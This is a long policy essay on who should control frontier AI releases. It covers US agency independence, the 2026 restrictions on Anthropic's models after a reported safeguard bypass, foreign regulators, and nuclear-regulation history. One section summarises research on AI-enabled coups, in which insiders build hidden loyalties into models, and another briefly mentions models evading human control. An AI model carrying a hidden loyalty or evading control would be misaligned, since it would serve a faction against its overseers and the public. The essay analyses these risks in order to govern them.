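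Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* presents the ruling as an opportunity because, it argues, federal agencies were never really independent. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, suggests giving some control to bodies outside government, with a federal agency as the final check. The president would still have power over that agency, though perhaps not over the private bodies.

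Under *Slaughter*, a federal body outside the courts can probably have a veto or a head whom the president cannot remove, but not both. Congress could also separate testing from refusal. Roberts contrasted the power to sue companies with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. A body that tested models and reported to Congress, but could not block anything, could probably keep a head whom the president could not remove. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already has such a head.

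A secure tester would still be useful. If its reports were public, an official who approved a dangerous model would have to do so despite a warning from someone the president could not silence. The tester would need legal access to the models. The case for its independence would weaken if the law made its findings automatically binding, because a court might well decide that it was then exercising executive power.

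Drafters also have to consider that a court might strike down the removal protection. The Supreme Court has usually struck out only the invalid clause and kept the rest of the agency in place, so the president would gain control of a licensing power that Congress had intended for someone else. Congress could prevent this by adding a clause that ended the licensing power if the protection fell, but the country would then have no gatekeeper until Congress passed another law.

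### Europe, Britain and China

EU data protection law takes almost the opposite approach. It requires the authorities that enforce it to act with "complete independence". In Germany, state governments supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies, and the German government argued that the phrase meant only independence from those companies. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2010, holding in case C-518/07 that the authorities must be free of any outside influence, including the state's. The court found that the mere risk of political influence was enough to break the rule, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please its supervisors.

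The judges also answered the objection that such a body would be undemocratic. A parliament or government may appoint the authority's leaders, legislation may define its powers, and courts may review its decisions. Roberts and the European judges were concerned about accountability, but the Europeans thought laws, reports and courts could provide enough of it.

Frontier models do not get the same treatment. The EU's AI Office sits within the European Commission, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes, so it is part of the EU's political executive. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it doesn't comply. OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion at Hugging Face to the European regulators as well as to the public, which showed that companies take the office seriously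 enough to report to it.

Commissioners must not take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some independence from them. But commissioners also run the EU's trade and industrial policy. They could be tempted to be lenient with an American model during a tariff dispute, or with a European one they hoped would catch up. A German data protection authority therefore has stronger protection from politicians than the office that supervises the most capable AI models.

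Moving the office's powers to a separate agency would be legally difficult. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's judges have limited how much discretion its institutions may hand to other bodies. In 2014 they allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban certain financial trades because the law defined its powers closely. An independent European AI gatekeeper would probably need a similarly precise mandate, and to write one, legislators would again have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

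Britain's AI Security Institute has less formal independence than either. It is part of a government department, and ministers could reorganise or close it without passing a law. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by the campaign group ControlAI, says the government has promised to turn the advisory institute into a statutory body. ControlAI wants that body to license training runs above 10²⁵ computational operations, large data centres and applications built on licensed models, with a board that could order a shutdown. The group calls this an independent regulator but would keep it under the same department, and proposes no rules on who could appoint or dismiss the board.

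Parliament could enact those rules, since no British court would strike down protection against removal as the US Supreme Court did, but it could also repeal them with an ordinary majority. European evidence suggests that Britain's strong rule of law would help such a regulator, but that its usual single-party governments would find it easier to interfere because they need few others to agree. British statutes can also make a regulator look less independent than it is. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers wide powers meant only for unexpected situations.

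In China the state is the gatekeeper. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they control release much more than training. The administration is the office of a Communist Party commission, and no election can bring in a different party, so independence from the government of the day has little meaning.

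Chinese regulators can refuse a service without worrying that a court will overrule them or that a company will lobby a rival party. They can also refuse it for reasons unrelated to physical danger, since the rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". Neither developers nor the public can appeal to an independent authority if the state blocks a safe model for its politics or approves a dangerous one that it wants for itself.

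## The power that a gatekeeper gains over AI

A president who can dismiss a gatekeeper's leaders gains much of the gatekeeper's power over developers and their customers. The danger depends on what the gatekeeper can do. It may be able to block a kind of model for everyone, choose who may release or use it, or attach conditions to approval.

Stopping everyone is the crudest of these powers and the hardest to use for private gain. If a gatekeeper bars all models above a certain level of capability, for developers and the government alike, all five or so frontier developers lose and no favoured customer gets the model instead. Officials could still exaggerate a danger or threaten a ban to get their way, but everyone would see the ban and few people would profit from it.

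A gatekeeper that chooses who may proceed can trade its decisions for money or support. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay costs a developer $2 billion. If four rivals split half of that business equally, each gains $250 million. The delayed company would have reason to offer the gatekeeper something, perhaps donations or public praise, to be let through, and its rivals would have reason to do the same to keep it out. The companies that the gatekeeper favours also have a reason to defend it against critics.

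A gatekeeper that can attach conditions to a release can use its power to delay to get other things. A developer facing a $2 billion loss will be tempted to accept any demand that costs it less, even one unrelated to safety. The gatekeeper could ask for a better safeguard, a discount for the army, or a model that answers questions about the president more gently. Both sides would want to hide that last demand. Customers notice when a product disappears, but they can't tell whether a model was released on a secret condition.

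### April to August 2026

The year's first restriction on access came from a company, Anthropic, which on 7 April announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others would get access to look for weaknesses in their own products. According to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the preview version had already found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic chose who could use a very powerful hacking tool without needing any official's approval.

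On 2 June Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed licensing. The disclaimer covers only what its own section of the order authorises, and the text in the Federal Register preserves any authority that other laws give to government departments. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Officials could therefore still use a licensing power from elsewhere, and they did so ten days later.

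Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners in cyber defence. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the safeguards could be bypassed.

The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied "until further notice" and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for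 everyone.

Export law allows this kind of speed. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that a particular action needs a licence, and Lutnick's letter appears to have worked this way. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a LawAI memo written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force, described these letters and predicted new uses of export controls for AI oversight. Export regulations also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but it is unsettled whether they cover a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, cites a Harvard Law Review analysis noting that the software never leaves the country.

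On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the government's first such request before a release. The limited preview began the following day. The government had to clear customers before they could use it, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but did not want it to become "the long-term default".

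Also on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

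The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, this time with conditions, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In under three weeks, the government had taken two models away from everyone, chosen who could have one of them back, and set terms for the return of both.

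OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI. A White House official objected to reports that the company had received approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with another official's statement in June that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

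The administration finished its voluntary testing framework at the start of August and went over it with companies on 4 August. The June order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official said the government did not have to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies would share the review.

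### The government's case and its critics

The administration had a serious argument for acting in June. Anthropic had treated Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and Fable was the same underlying model behind safeguards. Anyone who could get past the safeguards would have access to a model that even its developer thought the public should not have. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his account, including his complaint that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

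Officials also worried about China. According to a person quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A few weeks earlier, it had learned that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A government that believes a hostile state may be using a leading hacking tool cannot reasonably spend six months writing rules before it acts.

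Anthropic disputes most of this. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a person close to the company said it had not refused to resolve the problem, and that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's launch. The company also says officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result.

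If Anthropic is right about those tests, the shutdown deprived attackers of very little, and a delay that removes little risk is hard to justify. The company had a strong incentive to play down the flaw, but others can repeat its comparison. The suspicion about China is much harder to check because nobody has explained how the White House reached it. But the remedy fits that suspicion better than it fits the flaw, since a ban on foreign users would not stop an American criminal from exploiting Fable.

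Critics on the left and right objected less to stopping a model than to how the government did it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the president has taken control of model releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress, and that he has a record of using federal power against perceived enemies. It argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in name, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

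The Cato Institute dislikes formal licensing too, and expects that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would be captured and politicised. But it considers informal licensing worse in some respects. An agency created by Congress must act within its statute, publish reasons and hear appeals. In June Anthropic received only verbal evidence and had to negotiate in private to get its models back.

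Cato goes slightly too far when it writes that nobody had any recourse. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued over the controls, arguing that they exceeded the government's statutory authority. But the government lifted the controls a week later, and few lawsuits finish in 18 days. A company losing $22 million a day, as in the earlier example, could lose about $400 million in that time. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 would have been even harder to challenge, because OpenAI had agreed to a request and there was no order for a court to strike down.

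### Which abuses have happened

The best-documented favouritism was by nationality. The controls of 12 June applied only to foreigners, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. This follows from the purpose of export law, but it also gave the gatekeeper great power over people who could not vote it out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

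Favouritism between American companies is harder to establish. The administration's hostility to Anthropic is well documented. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how its models would be used, and a senior Pentagon official called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Sacks denies that the dispute affected the June decision. Two weeks after that decision the government restricted OpenAI as well, which makes it less likely that the aim was to help Anthropic's main competitor.

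The two companies did not get equal treatment, though. OpenAI received a request before launch, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw a model that was already on sale. Timing explains part of the difference, because Amazon raised the flaw only after Fable's release. It is reasonable to suspect retaliation, but nobody has proved it.

Amazon's part in the affair shows how a company can influence a gatekeeper that has no settled procedure. Amazon develops its own models, but it has also invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, so it had a lot to lose from the shutdown. Rasser argues that a system in which unvalidated corporate claims decide public outcomes is "the very definition of capture". Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, capture means repeatedly steering policy away from the public interest, and one warning, accurate or not, doesn't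 meet that definition. Relying on unchecked claims is still a bad way to decide, and a tester who could have checked Amazon's report before the order went out would have been valuable.

The Center for American Progress describes a cruder hypothetical case, in which the president blocks one company's model and approves a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

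The evidence is better for a less visible advantage that large developers have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, while companies outside the process cannot read even the final version. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework seems to exclude models with published weights. This exclusion might spare their developers a review, but it might also drive customers towards closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The unequal access to the rules is documented, but there is no documented intention to help the large companies.

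The Center for American Progress raises a hypothetical in which the administration declares the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, giving it early access, and leaves out the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything like this. Under the June order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and a party committee would not obviously qualify.

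Officials have already worked with lists of approved users, and the names of the trusted partners under the August framework are secret. A political party that received a model a month early could use it to write advertisements or, far more seriously, to find weaknesses in its opponent's computers, and the public would have no way of finding out. Secrecy does have a legitimate purpose, because publishing the names would tell thieves which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool. The government could instead publish the selection criteria and the number of partners, and show the names to members of Congress from both parties.

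Secret demands about content are also hypothetical, but here the administration's public conduct gives more cause for concern. Trump's executive order against "woke AI" applies to models that the government buys. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials going further and secretly making a model's release depend on its political content.

The conditions reported in June concerned security. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique that Amazon had found, and the filter also blocks some harmless requests from programmers. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI made many changes to its models during talks with officials. Outsiders do not have a full list of those changes. None of this is evidence of political demands, but a filter that stops a model from discussing a security flaw works in much the same way as one that stops it from criticising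 a minister, and users would find it hard to tell who had asked for a given filter.

### Control of AI and the seizure of power

These abuses would distort a market or an election. Some researchers fear that a small group could use the strongest AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that nobody seizes power alone. A plotter needs soldiers to obey, officials to run the ministries and technicians to keep communications working, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do most of their work, the plotter would no longer need them, and their refusal would no longer protect anyone.

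Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make a coup easier. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey the leader instead of the law. Insiders at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which might spread unnoticed through the government and the army. A few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. The takeover might be a military coup, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on the office one at a time.

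The argument depends on AI replacing people very broadly. The models of late 2026 can do days of skilled software work and break into computer systems, but they cannot patrol a capital or staff a ministry without people's help. The argument also depends on the plotters having much better AI than others. If the courts, the opposition and rival companies had similar AI, they would have a better chance of noticing and resisting a plot.

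A gatekeeper could lower the risk by testing models for hidden loyalties and refusing those that had them, provided the tests worked. By placing staff inside the companies, it could also make it harder for a chief executive to use an unreleased model unobserved. Davidson and colleagues favour more oversight of developers for reasons like these. They also want several independent parties to have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group is far ahead of everyone else.

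A gatekeeper that controls only release may extend the time during which insiders have better AI than the public. Suppose a developer finishes a new leading model every four months and uses it internally for one month before release. Insiders then have better AI than the public for a quarter of the time. If a 30-day review begins after that month, they have it for half the time.

The August framework might reduce the insiders' advantage, because it reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. But government reviewers would have the model during that month, while the public and perhaps most of the company would not. The framework also reportedly calls for detailed records of who uses the model, which could expose misuse if someone outside the administration can read them.

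A gatekeeper's three powers carry different risks here. A stop that binds everyone, including the government, gives nobody exclusive access. Choosing who may proceed creates exclusive access by design, and a secret condition could introduce the hidden loyalty that a test is meant to find. Officials may also persuade themselves that the state should keep the best models. On the day the controls on Anthropic ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which no government lets private citizens own.

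A gatekeeper whose head the president can fire at will would therefore probably lower the risk from a company's chief executive and raise the risk from a president. The added risk from a president is smaller than it looks, because the president already has considerable power over models, as the events of June showed. A law that created a gatekeeper but banned secret lists and conditions could leave a president less room for abuse than the present arrangement does, while a law that merely gave the existing practice a firm legal basis would leave more.

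### Who guards the guardians

Somebody has to make a gatekeeper obey such a law. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem in a satire about a husband who has his wife guarded, but she seduces the guards first. Leonid Hurwicz took the title of his 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, from Juvenal's question. Hurwicz had helped to found mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people who follow them produce a good result.

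Rules of this kind work only if people follow them. Hurwicz pointed out that people can make illegal moves, such as bribery, which the designer has left out of the game. An enforcer can deter these moves, but the enforcer is another player who can take a bribe. A second enforcer can watch the first but will need watching too, so the chain could go on forever. One way to end it is to find people at some point in the chain who will enforce the rules out of conviction, even when they would gain more by cheating.

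A chain of imperfect guardians can still help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an inspector, a judge and a legislative committee would each overlook an abuse 20 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three overlook it in 0.8 percent of cases. If one president chose all three for their loyalty, they might fail together, in close to 20 percent of cases. Adding another guardian controlled by the same president would do little except slow the process.

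Developers can also provide some check on a gatekeeper, because someone at the company knows about any secret demand an official makes. In June Anthropic publicly disputed the government's account within hours of receiving the letter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. But a company that expects another review in four months may prefer to keep quiet. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls could make developers less open with the government about their models.

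### What the safeguards cost

Speed matters most when a model may already be causing harm. Once the model is offline, deciding who can use it first and on what terms it returns can usually wait a few days. A law could therefore let a gatekeeper stop a model at short notice, but make any condition the gatekeeper sets void until it is published. The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Likely effect in June 2026 | Cost in speed | Cost in strength |
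|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Outsiders could have checked the claimed danger | Hours or days | Attackers may learn about a flaw |
| Equal rules | Officials would have had to compare Fable with rival models | Months to write the rules | The rules may miss a new kind of danger |
| Court review | Little, because the shutdown lasted 18 days | None if the model stops first | A judge may wrongly release a model |
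| Time limits | No change to the shutdown, but conditions would expire | None at first | A model may return with its fault unfixed |
| Legislative override | Probably none | None if it comes afterwards | Developers can lobby to reverse a sound refusal |

Publishing the reasons for a refusal has the smallest drawbacks. Attackers might exploit a flaw if officials described it before the company had fixed it, but officials need not keep it secret for long. Anthropic published an account of the problem on 30 June, once it had a new filter. A gatekeeper could announce the general reason for a refusal on the first day and add the technical evidence after the repair. Officials might invent a reason, but experts can refute a false technical claim more easily than they can challenge a refusal given without reasons.

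Applying the same rules to every developer would limit a gatekeeper's power to favor some companies over others. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for flaws in safeguards with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a flaw by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the gatekeeper had to apply this scale to every developer, it could not take one model off the market for something eight others could do without explaining the difference. Officials might well have had an explanation in June, since a flaw in the safeguards of a more capable model can be more dangerous.

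One weakness of the scale is that it comes from companies that would be subject to it. It is also designed for cyberattacks, so it would be of little use for judging a model that could evade human control. A gatekeeper needs some discretion for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it could be required to replace an improvised decision with a general rule within a few months.

Court review need not slow a gatekeeper down if the model is stopped before the hearing, which is not the order in Anthropic's leaked bill. Export controls are poorly suited to court review because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the general law that people use to challenge federal agencies. People can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the act. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any restriction on a model, whatever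 legal authority the government uses.

That would still miss requests like the one to OpenAI unless the law treated a request as a restriction. The law could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a model. It could also let a developer's customers challenge these requests, since a developer that fears the next review may not want to sue. But a judge who knows little about AI might put a dangerous model back on the market, and if its weights then became public, an appeal could not undo the mistake.

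Time limits would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 18 days, because even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order of 45 days. Time limits would be more useful for conditions. Anthropic's commitments extend to future models, and the reports of Lutnick's letter mention no end date. If every condition lapsed after a year, officials would have to justify it again, and a demand made in an emergency would be less likely to become permanent. But a useful security condition might also lapse because nobody renewed it in time.

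In the United States, Congress could rarely use a legislative override against a gatekeeper's decision that the president supported. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own. It has to pass a law, and if the president vetoes that law, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto.

A law could avoid this problem by making long restrictions expire unless Congress voted to extend them. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a restriction in place, and Congress would no longer need two-thirds majorities to end one. But developers would only have to lobby for delay, and a divided Congress could release a dangerous model by failing to vote. This trade-off makes more sense for a list of favoured users or a condition about content than for a refusal that applies equally to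 everyone.

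## How regulators of nuclear power, medicines, aircraft and embryo research fared

Governments had gatekeepers for dangerous technologies long before frontier AI, and several have survived scandals, reorganisations and hostile ministers. It helps to know whether each one could refuse approval, whether it did, who funded it, who could dismiss its heads, and what made it more or less independent over time.

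### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear reactors and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. The AEC already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, and now it also had to promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it. Congress funded the AEC, which had good formal protection from the White House because a president could remove its five commissioners only for cause. It could refuse any reactor, because a company needed one permit to build and a second to load fuel and start up.

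The pressure on the AEC came from its own mission. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the AEC's successor, describes officials who feared that strict rules would drive investors away. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC wanted reactors built even faster, and threatened to have the government build them if private firms held back.

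The first hard case came in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

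The commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one. One of the three, Harold Vance, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. They called the permit conditional because the company still had to answer the safety questions before it could run the reactor. By then the company would have spent its money on construction, which would have made a refusal much more painful. The reactor got its operating licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the core melted, though very little radioactivity escaped.

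Congress reacted to the permit long before the accident. In 1957 it made the expert panel a permanent statutory body, made the panel's reports on licence applications public and required public hearings. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it badly wanted, which insured reactor owners against very large claims. Congressional staff also considered giving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people.

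The AEC did sometimes stand up to the industry. In 1964 its staff judged a site at Bodega Head, north of San Francisco, unsuitable because of the earthquake risk, and the utility gave up the project. Walker and Wellock also credit the regulatory staff with imposing many requirements that companies opposed. But the agency's downfall was its handling of bad news about emergency cooling, the system that is supposed to flood a reactor's core if it loses its normal coolant.

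In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small electrically heated model. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the original coolant. The result was alarming, but it did not show that real systems would fail, because the model core was 9 inches long and a real one was 144 inches. The AEC knew less than it should have because it had diverted safety research money to the breeder programme. It tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and rushed out interim rules before its task force had finished its work. Public hearings on those rules took up 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts.

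In 1974 Congress split the agency. According to NRC's *Our History*, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the split. Critics wanted stricter safety rules, while President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up.

All three AI bills now in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also exists to promote American business. The AEC had a similar conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it, and protecting its commissioners from removal did not resolve it. They were secure in their jobs when they approved the Detroit reactor.

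### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission after 1975

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975. It kept the expert panel and the removal protection, and by law no more than three of its five commissioners may come from one party. Fees from the companies it regulates now pay for most of its budget. Walker and Wellock judge that the goal of promoting nuclear power was less likely to override safety decisions at the NRC than at the AEC, though the NRC employed both historians and has an interest in the comparison.

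Separation did not immediately make the new agency good at its job. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. The NRC then set up an office to do so and stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant site. The SAFE draft proposes a similar arrangement, with evaluators inside AI companies.

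Outright refusals are rare, because a company that expects one usually withdraws or changes its plans. But in January 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho. The start-up, which Sam Altman then chaired, had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems.

The main complaint against the NRC is that it became too cautious. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Executive Order 14300, Federal Register, 2025) states that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It attributes the decline to the agency's fear of remote risks and its hourly fees for applicants. Those figures do not show how much of the decline was the NRC's fault. Utilities cancelled many reactors that already had permits, as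 construction costs soared and electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast. The criticism of the fees is fair, though, because an agency that bills by the hour earns less when it finishes early.

The order reverses that incentive. The NRC must decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and a cap on the total hourly fees it can charge enforces the deadline. If the cap covers 10,000 hours and a difficult review takes 13,000, the agency must fund the last 3,000 itself, which gives its managers a reason to stop asking questions. The deadline can pause only when the applicant is at fault. However, missing the deadline does not automatically grant a licence, so the NRC still has the stronger default.

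Under the order, the NRC's mission must include facilitating nuclear power, and the agency must consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy when it issues licences. Congress had already told the NRC, in a 2024 law, not to limit those benefits unnecessarily. The two changes restore part of the double role that Congress abolished in 1974.

Three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson was the first commissioner to be fired since the agency began, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The email dismissing him gave no reason. Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same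 direction". Democratic senators objected in *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson* that the law allowed removal only for cause, but that objection would probably fail after *Trump v. Slaughter*. By January 2026 the commission had five members again, with a Republican majority of three to two, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

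The NRC then rewrote its procedures. A rule finalised in October 2026 aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, whereas earlier hearings often took several years (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). A rule announced in November confines the expert panel, whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956, to safety-significant issues, such as those that novel designs raise (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The panel's current chairman and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, both support this change, but their support is less informative because the president can fire Nieh.

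Under another October rule, which may matter more, the NRC will rely directly on safety authorisations that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already given to demonstration reactors when companies want to build commercial versions. The executive order calls for the NRC to review only the new risks of commercial use, not those the two departments have already dealt with. Wellock and Boyle (2025) explain in *Atomic Fission* that the Department of Energy absorbed the agency that had inherited the AEC's development work. The judgement of a department that promotes nuclear power will therefore settle part of the safety case.

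Within 18 months, a president changed the NRC's mission, deadlines, income and membership, while the statute that created it stayed in force. This doesn't prove that the NRC has licensed an unsafe reactor, and some of its old delays probably improved safety very little.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

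Japan's parliament appointed ten people from outside government, including a seismologist, a chemist and two lawyers, to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. Their report, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, came out in 2012 after 900 hours of hearings. It concluded that relations between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) quotes the finding that regulators had either deliberately put off safety measures or made decisions in their own organisation's interest.

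The inquiry found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to. The inquiry also traced the power companies' long efforts to delay or soften new rules. This evidence comes much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture than most accusations do.

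In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The law also restricted the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. But most of the staff had come from NISA, because few other people in Japan knew how to do the work.

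The government still had some influence through reappointment. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose strict approach to earthquake risk had annoyed power companies and ruling-party politicians, left in 2014 when his first term ended. One of the two new members that year was a nuclear engineer who had accepted money from the industry. European governments also usually remove regulators they find difficult by not reappointing them.

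In November 2024, however, the authority formally rejected the restart of the Tsuruga 2 reactor because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor building. This was the first rejection under the rules adopted after Fukushima, and by then 17 reactors had passed. The operator, Japan Atomic Power, had applied in 2015. The authority suspended the review for a time after discovering that the company had rewritten descriptions of its drilling samples without disclosing the changes.

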